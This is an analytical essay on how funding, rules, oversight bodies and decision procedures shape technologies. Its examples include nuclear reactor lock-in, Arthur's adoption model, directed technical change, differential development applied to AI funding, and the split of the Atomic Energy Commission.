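# How institutional governance shapes the trajectory of powerful technologies

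## What institutions can change about a technology

Technology governance consists of the laws, public agencies, funding decisions, standards and procedures that direct or limit how people develop and use a technology. It shapes the technology's trajectory, meaning which designs engineers build, how fast, for whom and for which uses. In most countries, a public authority must approve a new type of passenger jet before an airline can fly it, a reactor before a utility can start it and a new medicine before a drug company can sell it. Most software has reached its users without anyone's permission. Governments are now deciding how strictly to govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they look for precedents mainly in nuclear technology, aviation and biotechnology.

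Institutions can change a technology's direction, its pace and the conditions of its use. Distinguishing these is useful because a measure can succeed in changing one and fail to change another.

Institutions can change a technology's direction, meaning which of the possible designs is chosen. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) give early nuclear power as an example in their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology. Governments wanted fissile material for bombs and an energy supply that did not depend on other countries. These aims closely shaped the first reactor designs and often outweighed poor economics.

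Pace is how quickly a technology develops and spreads, and institutions can change it unintentionally. In an example from the same essay, Soviet factory managers earned rewards by meeting quarterly output targets, so a new product that required retooling the plant was mostly a risk to them. A 1965 reform tied their rewards more closely to profit, which should have helped. But central planners still set prices, and the most profitable products were old ones whose production costs had fallen well below the official price. Managers kept making those, and innovation slowed.

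Conditions of use are the rules about who may use a technology, where and for what. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, from Issues in Science and Technology, uses the history of the polygraph, or lie detector, to show how much these rules can vary for one machine. After the 1922 trial of James Frye, a federal court ruled that scientific evidence was inadmissible unless it came from methods that scientists generally accepted, and the polygraph failed that test. Employers did not have to meet that standard, and in 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that more than a million polygraph tests a year were given for hiring outside the federal government. Congress did not bar most private employers from using the tests in hiring until 1988.

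### Four levers

Institutions act on a trajectory mainly through funding, rules, oversight bodies and decision procedures.

Funding can sustain a design before it can compete in the market. The US military, for example, backed semiconductor electronics when solid-state devices were still worse than vacuum tubes by most commercial measures. Rules permit, forbid or require particular activities. *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material a government monopoly, which kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended the law in 1954. Oversight bodies check that developers and operators keep a technology safe and lawful. Before Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote its own ordinance on genetic engineering in 1977, its citizens' review board called for a standing biohazards committee and regular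 laboratory inspections. Decision procedures determine who must consider a question before anyone acts. A 1974 US law, for example, requires a local board to review federally funded research on human subjects and to include at least one member who represents nonscientific concerns.

None of these levers gives institutions fine control over a technology. The military wanted smaller electronics and got them, but the integrated circuit succeeded rather than the approach the military had first favoured. Levers can also have unintended effects. Competition law, for example, was not meant to choose between computer designs, but it helped IBM's come to dominate the market. According to MacKenzie and Wajcman, years of antitrust litigation were part of the reason IBM let other manufacturers copy its personal computer. Apple refused to license its own design and ended up in a niche.

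### The agencies

A few public bodies appear repeatedly in the history of these technologies, and they differ considerably in what they can compel.

The first institution to govern nuclear technology was the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that took over the American nuclear complex from the War Department under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave its licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can refuse or withdraw a reactor's licence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

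The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with roots in a 1944 treaty, sets standards that national authorities write into their own law. From the 1920s to the 1940s, British and American internationalists campaigned to go further and take aviation, and later atomic energy, out of national hands. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay covering this episode, finds echoes of those failed plans in the more modest international oversight that did come about.

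The main American bodies for biology and medicine are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. The NIH funds most federally supported biomedical research and can attach safety conditions to its grants. It did so in 1976, when it required the researchers it funded to follow guidelines based largely on the recommendations of a scientists' meeting at Asilomar, California.

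The AI bodies are much younger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. It tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before their release, and companies take part voluntarily, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST has recently begun to also call the center CAISSI, and to write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing and research for the British government, and like CAISI it cannot block a release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the binding duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

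### The argument that competition decides

Technological determinism, in its strong form, holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adjust. If that is true, an agency can be diligent and still make little difference to where a technology ends up. Academics mostly used the term to dismiss one another's claims until Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set out to make the idea respectable in a 2015 paper, "On Technological Determinism".

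Dafoe's most useful contribution is a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Older versions of determinism tended to leave unclear how people could end up with a technology they did not want. Dafoe's explanation is economic and military competition. If one state or firm adopts a machine that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals must copy the machine or lose ground. Over time, the competitive arrangements survive, even in places where most people would have preferred something else. Nobody has to plan this, and a regulator in a single country can decide only whether that country keeps up or loses ground.

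Dafoe limits this claim mainly by scale, and treats the process as one case of a broader theory of selection that also accommodates his opponents' findings. Politics and accident may have plenty of influence within one firm or one decade, but selection among many rivals over a long time may remove the differences they produce.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply a much less qualified version of this argument to AI. (Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice.) They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly fixed which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886,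 and Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. The essay also lists restrictions that failed, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century and the American attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that ideas arrive when their components are ready. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, such as which version spreads and under what rules, where most governance operates. The failed bans are more relevant. Barnett and colleagues also address the two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries could hold back nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity did nearly the same job for nearly the same money. Human cloning, they say, has been feasible for only about a generation, and any competitive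 advantage from it would take many decades to appear. In their view, societies cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, although "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". That is a large concession, since it leaves pace and conditions of use at least partly open.

### The reply from historians and sociologists

The best-known statement of the opposing view, by MacKenzie and Wajcman, predates Dafoe's paper. They split determinism into two claims. The first is that technologies have social effects. They accept much of this and object only to crude versions, such as the theory that the stirrup produced feudalism, because the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. They reject the second claim, that technical change comes from outside society, driven by science or by its own momentum. They think this belief does political harm because people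 who hold it ask how to adapt to a technology and stop asking how to shape it.

Their evidence is mostly paired cases in which the same starting point led to different results. American and Soviet engineers both began their post-war missile work from the German V-2, but they developed significantly different missiles. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben went from synthesising ammonia to wood alcohol and then to petrol made from coal. Du Pont, in the United States, took the first two steps but not the third, which suggests that the sequence was not simply a natural technical progression. The German state wanted to be independent of imported raw materials in wartime, while Du Pont worked in a very different environment. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a book on missile guidance, MacKenzie argues that even the accuracy of nuclear missiles was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

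These cases are weaker evidence against Dafoe than they first appear. American and Soviet missile designs diverged, but both countries built intercontinental missiles within a few years of each other, which people living within range of them may well see as convergence. The petrol example complicates both sides' arguments. The German state was preparing for war, which is the pressure Dafoe has in mind, but the example also shows that competition can push two countries towards different technologies when their circumstances differ.

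MacKenzie and Wajcman concede that market competition forces technical change on firms, and that war and the threat of war do the same to states. They dispute how much these pressures determine. A design that is best for an employer may not be best for the workers, so "the best technology wins" leaves open whose standard applies. A design that gains an early lead, for whatever reason, also tends to attract the effort that improves it, so it may become superior because it was chosen.

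More recent writers have applied the dispute to AI. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers the Mechanize essay by arguing that people can still influence which technologies come first. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that people can govern innovations because people make them. That reason is not enough by itself, since people also make arms races and have often been unable to stop them. A better argument is that the competitive pressure determinists describe comes partly from people acting on a belief in determinism. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that the conviction that AI is bound to transform society creates pressure to develop it first.

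A comparative case study of AI developers, *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), links competitive pressure to shorter timelines for governance, as one would expect from Dafoe's mechanism. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise that regulation makes a country lose its lead, and argues from the history of nuclear power and biotechnology that regulation supports technological leadership. If that is right, selection would sometimes favour well-governed countries, and competition would not be a reason to avoid regulation.

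### What each side would have to show

Determinists who argue that institutions matter little need to show that rivals under different rules arrived at the same designs at about the same time. A list of failed bans is not enough. Where a rule did make one country diverge, they need to show that competition reversed the divergence before it had done much good or harm. They also need to say in advance which technologies their argument covers. The exemptions that Barnett and colleagues make for nuclear power and cloning are plausible, but if determinists explain each successful restriction afterwards by saying that competition was too weak, no case could count against their theory.

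Someone who holds that institutions do shape technology must instead show that a workable alternative existed and that an institution's decision, rather than cost or physics, ruled it out. Good case studies can often show this. It is harder to show that the difference lasted while rivals were free to exploit it, and many histories stop too early to tell. MacKenzie and Wajcman admit that case studies alone are unlikely to persuade a convinced determinist, who will always reply that the better technology wins in the long run.

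How long a restriction delays a technology matters a great deal to a regulator. If it delays a dangerous technology by only fifteen years, a determinist can count it as a failure, but the people who used those years to work out safer designs would not. Determinists and their critics disagree less than their rhetoric suggests about whether institutions can change a technology's pace and conditions of use. They disagree mainly about whether institutions can change its direction when it has large advantages and no close substitute.

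Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the true test of whether institutions can change a technology's course. The evidence is mixed. Several states built them despite international efforts to stop the spread, as a determinist would predict. Yet only nine states have them today, though many others could have built them, and no state has used one in war since 1945. *Silicon Sovereigns* offers the limits on weapons of mass destruction as one of the better examples of control over a technology. These limits may be due to treaties and inspections, or to fear of retaliation, which is itself a form of military competition.

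## Choosing what to fund before one design becomes entrenched

A funder has the most influence over a technology's direction while several designs are still competing, but at that stage nobody knows much about how any of them will turn out. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

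Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers and lawmakers in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design or use, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution, leaded petrol or dependence on oil. Decades later the harms were easy to see but hard to undo, because so many other technologies had come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, explains that waiting is tempting partly because many effects appear only once people have deployed a technology widely and built it into social and economic life.

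Collingridge expected most attempts to escape the dilemma to fail because they rely on better forecasting, and people who decide early cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised these people to choose options that would be easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply.

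To keep one design from becoming entrenched, funders can support several at once and prefer many small units to a few large ones. If nobody knows what it would cost to fix a mistake, they can also favour designs with low fixed costs, so that they lose less money when a project turns out badly. Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The same features often make a technology cheaper to run, so a funder who wants flexibility usually has to give up some economies of scale.

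Forecasts can make the problem worse. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners feared shortages, so they assumed generous growth in demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers then used more because supply was plentiful, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Smaller stations and energy efficiency looked risky throughout, because planners thought the main mistake would be failing to meet the forecast demand.

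Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much of it to buy. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Future mistakes might also be trivial or rare, and then money spent on being able to correct them would be wasted. Collingridge partly answered this by arguing that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right for features such as lead time and unit size, which an engineer can read off a design, but a funder still would not know what those features are worth. Croy makes a more modest proposal that is easier to follow, which is that when knowledge is scarce, funders should support a varied set of designs and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

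### How a design gets locked in

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a more exact account of how entrenchment happens in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and in a better-known version in 1989. His model applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. Manufacturers may learn to make them more cheaply, or each user may benefit when others use them too. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. A railway benefits more from a particular gauge when more of its connecting lines use it.

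The model is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose two designs, A and B, compete for adopters of two kinds. The first kind values A at 10 and B at 8, and the second kind values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later. Someone of the first kind will therefore choose B when

8 + 0.1 × (adopters of B) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of A).

Subtracting 8 from both sides and dividing by 0.1 shows that people who would otherwise prefer A choose B once B leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everybody chooses B, so its lead grows with each new adopter.

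| B's lead over A | B's advantage for someone who prefers A | B's advantage for someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 10 | −1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |

If the two kinds of adopter are equally common and arrive in random order, each design has an even chance of winning. The lead shifts back and forth until one design is 21 adopters ahead, which takes 441 adopters on average. Nobody can predict which design will win, even though every adopter chooses sensibly.

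A large early buyer can change these odds cheaply. If a government buys ten units of A before anyone else buys, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 74 percent. If it buys 21, A is certain to win. Reversing the result later costs much more. When B leads by 30, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 will persuade someone who prefers A to choose it. When B leads by 100, the same person needs more than 8, and someone who prefers B needs more than 12. This rising cost illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, and it is why Arthur warned that standard policy measures, which work by small adjustments, cannot always shift a locked-in market.

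A design can become locked in without being the wrong one. In the example above, A and B are equally good overall, and either result disappoints half the adopters. Suppose instead that everyone values A at 10 and B at 8, and that each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of A by choosing it, or 0.15 to the value of B. Everyone chooses A because it is better when they choose. But with more than 40 adopters, they would have been better off if they had all chosen B. With 100, A would be worth 20 to each of them, while B would have been worth 23. A funder could have prevented this by paying the first 14 adopters to take B, at a total cost of a little over 14. But the funder would have needed to know that B would improve faster, which people usually do not know early on.

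The result also depends on returns continuing to grow as more people adopt a design. If extra adopters stop adding value after the first 15, a lead can never be worth more than 1.5, and nobody in the original example abandons their preferred design. Markets like that can support several designs for a long time. Before worrying about lock-in, a funder should find out what makes a technology improve with use and how soon that improvement stops.

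### Why most reactors use ordinary water

Nuclear power is a well-known case in which public money may have caused lock-in. A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away and, in most designs, a moderator to slow neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s engineers were also working on reactors that used heavy water, graphite cooled by gas, liquid sodium or molten salt. Most power reactors today use light water. The economist Robin Cowan argued in "Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in" (1990) that this was largely because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines.

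The Navy needed a reactor that was compact, reliable and available soon. Under Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its nuclear programme, it put a water-cooled reactor in the *Nautilus*, which first went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. It also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but had trouble with it and replaced it with a water-cooled one. Rickover's organisation then led the construction of the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, using the water-cooled technology it already knew. The plant began supplying electricity in 1957. A study from NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, describes the American commercial light-water reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme.

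The AEC had enough money to turn this head start into an industry. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the AEC accounted for about 20 percent of federal research and development spending just after the war and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40 percent of the AEC's research budget on average, which would be 4 to 8 percent of all federal research spending if that share held throughout. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The study estimates that, through 2005, this protection was worth at least as much as the AEC's entire civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972, but calls the value highly uncertain.

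In Cowan's account, light water was well ahead by the time utilities wanted to buy reactors, and it was entrenched before its rivals were ready to compete. General Electric and Westinghouse attracted customers by selling early plants at fixed prices. They lost money on these plants but gained more experience. American support helped spread the design to Europe. France gave up its own gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors for light water in 1969. Britain stayed with gas cooling much longer before ordering a light-water plant, and Canada kept its heavy-water design and exported it to several countries.

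American rivals to the light-water reactor did badly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969, but the programme lost its funding in the 1970s. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, an opinion piece in Physics Today, puts much of the responsibility on Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover's who directed reactor development at the AEC. Its writer was a young employee of the reactor division at Los Alamos when it suddenly closed, and later searched public records for the reason. Shaw concentrated the civilian programme on a sodium-cooled "fast breeder" that would produce more fuel than it used. Congress stopped funding the main demonstration plant in 1983, and the United States never had a commercial fleet of breeders. The AEC had given up many of its alternatives for a design that did not succeed. By Collingridge's standard this was a mistake,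 whatever the merits of light water, because a funder with several programmes still running could have changed course more cheaply.

The claim that light water was inferior is harder to prove. A light-water core is compact for the power it produces, and utilities already knew how to run steam plants. Other designs also had problems that more money might not have solved. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors took a very long time to build. The French decision is also evidence of light water's merit, because France abandoned a working design of its own. By 1969, however, light water had received well over a decade of heavy investment, so the French were comparing a mature design with a less developed one.

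The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who criticised lock-in theories in the 1990s, argued that an outcome is inefficient in a meaningful sense only if people could have known about a better choice at the time and made it at reasonable cost. Cowan's history does not clearly meet that standard, but it makes a good case that military and civilian funding determined which design matured first. We don't know whether another design would have been better with the same support, partly because no government gave one that support.

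A narrower lesson for funders from the Navy's role is that the first large buyer's requirements may remain in a design long after it has found other uses. The Navy wanted a small reactor for a vessel surrounded by seawater, so it had no reason to pay for a way to cool a much larger reactor on land after shutdown. Utilities wanted these larger reactors, and removing the heat that their cores continue to produce after shutdown became one of the main safety problems.

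### Whether money and prices redirect invention

One case cannot show how reliably funding changes the direction of research. Economists have studied this more generally as directed technical change, the idea that inventors work on whatever promises them the best return. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents the standard environmental model, in which goods can be produced with "clean" or "dirty" inputs and researchers choose which to improve. When the two are close substitutes, researchers prefer the more advanced sector, because an improvement there reaches a larger market. If dirty technology is ahead, it therefore attracts more research and moves further ahead.

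A simplified example shows why timing matters. Suppose the return to research in each sector is proportional to how productive that sector already is. Dirty technology has a productivity of 150 and clean technology 100, and a decade of research raises productivity by half in whichever sector receives it. Without a policy, all the research goes to the dirty sector. A subsidy that raises the return to clean research by slightly more than 50 percent moves all of it to the clean sector, which catches up after ten years. The government can withdraw the subsidy soon afterwards, because researchers will choose clean technology without it. If the government waits ten years before acting, dirty technology reaches 225. The subsidy must then exceed 125 percent, and catching up takes twenty years.

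In the full model, too, temporary taxes and subsidies are enough if the two inputs are sufficiently substitutable, and delay makes the transition longer and more expensive. The best policy combines a tax on pollution with a subsidy for clean research, because a tax alone would have to be very high. In an extension with two groups of countries, Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation by the richer group alone may be enough to avoid disaster, again if the inputs are close substitutes. This bears on the argument that competition between countries defeats any regulation, because if a few leading countries can make the safer technology the more productive one, others may adopt it out of self-interest.

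The case for a temporary subsidy depends on the condition about substitutes. Clean and dirty electricity can run the same refrigerator, but for many technologies it is unclear whether a safer version can do the same job. If it cannot, the model does not support the conclusion that a temporary subsidy would be enough.

Evidence from real firms suggests that prices redirect invention. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) assembled data on car-industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty, then compared firms' patenting with the fuel prices they faced, including tax. Firms facing higher prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. The change in both directions suggests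 that high prices shifted research from dirty technologies to clean ones, rather than just increasing research of every kind.

The study also found the path dependence that Arthur's and Acemoglu's models predict. Firms tended to continue with the kind of invention, clean or dirty, that they had done before. The kind of knowledge that others around them had accumulated also influenced them. Aghion and colleagues used these results to simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty.

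This is better evidence than a single history because it compares many firms under different conditions. But patents vary widely in value, and a patented invention may never be used in a car. The study is also mainly about prices. A fuel tax rewards any invention that saves fuel and leaves firms to find it, while a research grant requires an official to choose a project. Evidence that the tax works is therefore only indirect evidence that grants work, and it doesn't show that officials choose projects well.

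### Advancing protective technologies first

People broadly agree on what counts as clean energy, an advantage that many safety problems lack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general approach called differential technological development. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he argued that people should try to delay technologies that raise the risk of a catastrophe and hasten those that reduce it, rather than slow all technology down out of fear.

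Bostrom's proposal is compatible with technological determinism. He also put forward a "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain all the important capabilities that technology makes possible. Even if that is true, the order in which they arrive may be open. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and suggests that this would have prevented the great epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

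In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into a guide for funders and regulators. They recommend looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and how each one affects the risks of the others. Three types can reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm the dangerous technology can do without changing it. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals did.

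Current work on encryption is a clear example of developing a defence before the threat exists. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most of the encryption that protects communications today, so cryptographers are developing methods that should withstand one. The danger is specific, the defence acts on it directly, and engineers can add the new methods to existing systems.

Safety features that arrive late often work less well. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using the weapon without a code. According to Sandberg, the military resented them, installation lagged for years, and some codes may have been deliberately set to zeros. If a funder pays for a safety device after an organisation has settled its habits, people may work around it.

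The approach requires funders to tell in advance which technologies are protective and to change how fast they arrive. There is decent evidence that the second is possible. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each brought their goals forward by a decade or more, though they used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more ordinary example. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, and at that rate ten doublings reduce the price by almost 90 percent. Early purchases therefore made later modules cheaper. Solar power also had to compete with fossil fuels that were already entrenched, which supports the suggestion in the original version of *Differential technology development* that the approach can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

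Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones is often much harder. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, worked out how surfaces of different shapes scatter radar waves. Soviet military censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth aircraft. A civilian grant officer is unlikely to judge every project correctly when even military censors missed this use.

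Sandberg suggests that a danger is easier to anticipate when it follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Physicists could tell before anyone had built a nuclear weapon that it would be more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions. The danger of making a virus more transmissible is obvious for a similar reason. Work that has many indirect effects, or that involves general-purpose tools, is much harder to classify.

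Having many funders helps protective work but makes dangerous work harder to stop. One funder who recognises a useful project can start it even if several others have turned it down. But one mistaken funder can also start a harmful project that all the others have refused, which Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. Differential development is therefore more promising as a way to add neglected research than to prevent dangerous research. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the Sandbrink paper, makes the suitably modest claim that anticipating effects and changing the timing are both "sometimes viable".

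### What AI money favours

AI is a difficult case for this approach because the same ability can be protective or dangerous depending on who has it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, gives the example of finding software flaws, which defenders can do to repair a system and attackers can do to break in. A funder can still favour defence by paying for work that only defenders need, such as writing repairs and getting them installed, or by giving defenders access first.

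The same paper raises a problem with relying on AI to speed up safety research. Automated researchers make the fastest progress on goals they can measure, and safety is harder to measure than capability. Automation could therefore widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about controlling them, even if both kinds of research go faster. This is a reason for public funders to pay for better ways to measure safety, which would also help everyone else's research.

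*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic about a world in which governments regulate AI lightly and rely on faster development of defences. This would be sufficient only if defences worked against every type of weapon of mass destruction that AI might help someone build. The paper considers that unlikely because some future weapons may be much easier to make than to defend against. It accepts that the approach could still reduce some risks. Judging the approach by those risks seems right, since a vaccine programme is worth having even though it does nothing about cyberattacks.

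Public money in 2025 went mainly towards using AI and making it more capable. By July of that year the US Defense Department had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. In the same month the UK AI Security Institute and its partners announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The comparison is rough, because the American figures are ceilings and the two governments have very different budgets, but any one of those agreements could be worth about ten times as much as the fund. The White House's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended a federal research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, but did not give it a budget. (Money for oversight bodies is a separate problem from money for safety research.)

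Governments can influence how AI companies design their models through the conditions they attach to purchases, as well as through how much they buy. A July 2025 executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that met its standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The government could in principle ask for security tests or incident reports in the same way. Such conditions work best while the government is an important customer, which it may not remain for long in a market with so many private buyers.

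AI is a mixed case on Collingridge's four signs. Customers can often replace one language model with another in weeks, and developers release new ones several times a year, but the data centres and power supplies behind them are large, expensive and slow to build. Spending public money on general computing capacity therefore leaves more options open than spending it on facilities that suit only one kind of chip or one company's systems.

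### Questions for a funder

Before committing money, a funder should ask which alternatives will disappear if this design receives most of the support, and what it would cost to keep at least one of them going. A small research programme often costs little compared with a demonstration plant, and it retains people who know how to do the work. The funder should also ask whose requirements the design was meant to satisfy. If the first buyer is a navy and the eventual users are electricity companies, someone needs to check early whether the design suits both.

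It also helps to decide in advance what result would show that the choice was wrong, how soon that result could appear and who would be free to report it. Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic about technologies their own organisations support, so the people who assess a programme should not depend on it for their careers. For a protective technology, the main question is whether it acts directly on the harm, as screening orders for dangerous DNA sequences does. Research that might make a whole field safer through several intermediate steps is much harder to assess, and may help the dangerous work just as much. If a subsidy is meant to be temporary, the funder should be able to say what cost or performance would allow it to end.

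Several signs suggest that it is too late to choose another design, or at least that switching will be expensive. Competitors may argue only about how to improve the dominant design and no longer propose others. Training courses, suppliers and safety rules may all be built around it, so that a rival design would require replacing them too. The closure of the last laboratories working on alternatives is a particularly bad sign, because their knowledge can be lost within a few years. Officials may also justify expanding the technology with forecasts that its earlier expansion helped make true.

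Once one design is entrenched, a small grant to a rival will probably accomplish little, as the subsidies in Arthur's model show. The funder can instead pay for a sustained effort on a substitute, as governments did with solar power, or for work to make the entrenched design safer.

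## Placing the safety regulator and protecting its independence

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for much of the reactor development of the 1950s and 1960s and also decided whether the resulting plants were safe enough to run. It had a dual mandate, a duty both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety. When dual mandates fail, governments usually move safety regulation to a separate body. They then have to decide whether one person or a commission should run it, and who may dismiss its leaders.

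### The case for each arrangement

Keeping promotion and safety in one organisation has advantages. The engineers who design a machine often know best how it can fail, and they can remove a hazard more cheaply from a drawing than from a finished plant. If safety moves elsewhere, two organisations compete for the same few specialists, and the regulator's staff need time to learn what the designers already know. A regulator with only a safety mandate also has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident but will rarely notice a useful product it delayed.

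Rickover's naval reactor programme is probably the best example of the combined model. His office directed the design of the Navy's reactors, trained the crews and enforced safety, and the Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. But Rickover had no industry to build up, and the Navy's own sailors lived next to the reactors. A civilian agency that promotes an industry is under pressure from companies and deadlines to approve things, while the most visible effect of its safety work is usually delay. Outsiders also cannot tell whether its reassurances are based on evidence or meant to sell the technology.

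Whether to have a single head or a commission is a separate choice. The NRC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Such commissions deliberate more and bring more perspectives to a decision, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. Members who disagree can also publish their reasons, which gives outsiders early warning of problems. A single administrator can act faster, and everyone knows who is responsible. The FAA's administrator has a five-year term but no protection from dismissal.

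### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue its weapons programme, encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of its origins, a growing number of critics during the 1960s charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

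The most damaging dispute was about emergency cooling, the backup system meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. Small-scale tests in Idaho cast doubt on whether the emergency water would reach the core. At hearings that began in 1972, the public learned that some of the AEC's specialists shared these doubts and that managers had discouraged them from speaking up. Milton Shaw controlled the research on light-water safety while also concentrating the civilian programme on the breeder reactor.

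By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the same agency should not both promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. The government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount that the act divided the AEC into the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

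The first serious test of the new arrangement came in March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the NRC regulated, since most of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC's regulatory branch and brought its habits with them.

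The same investigators concluded that the NRC was not organised or managed well enough to pursue safety effectively. The President's Commission recommended replacing the five-member commission with a single administrator whom the president could remove. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chair more power.

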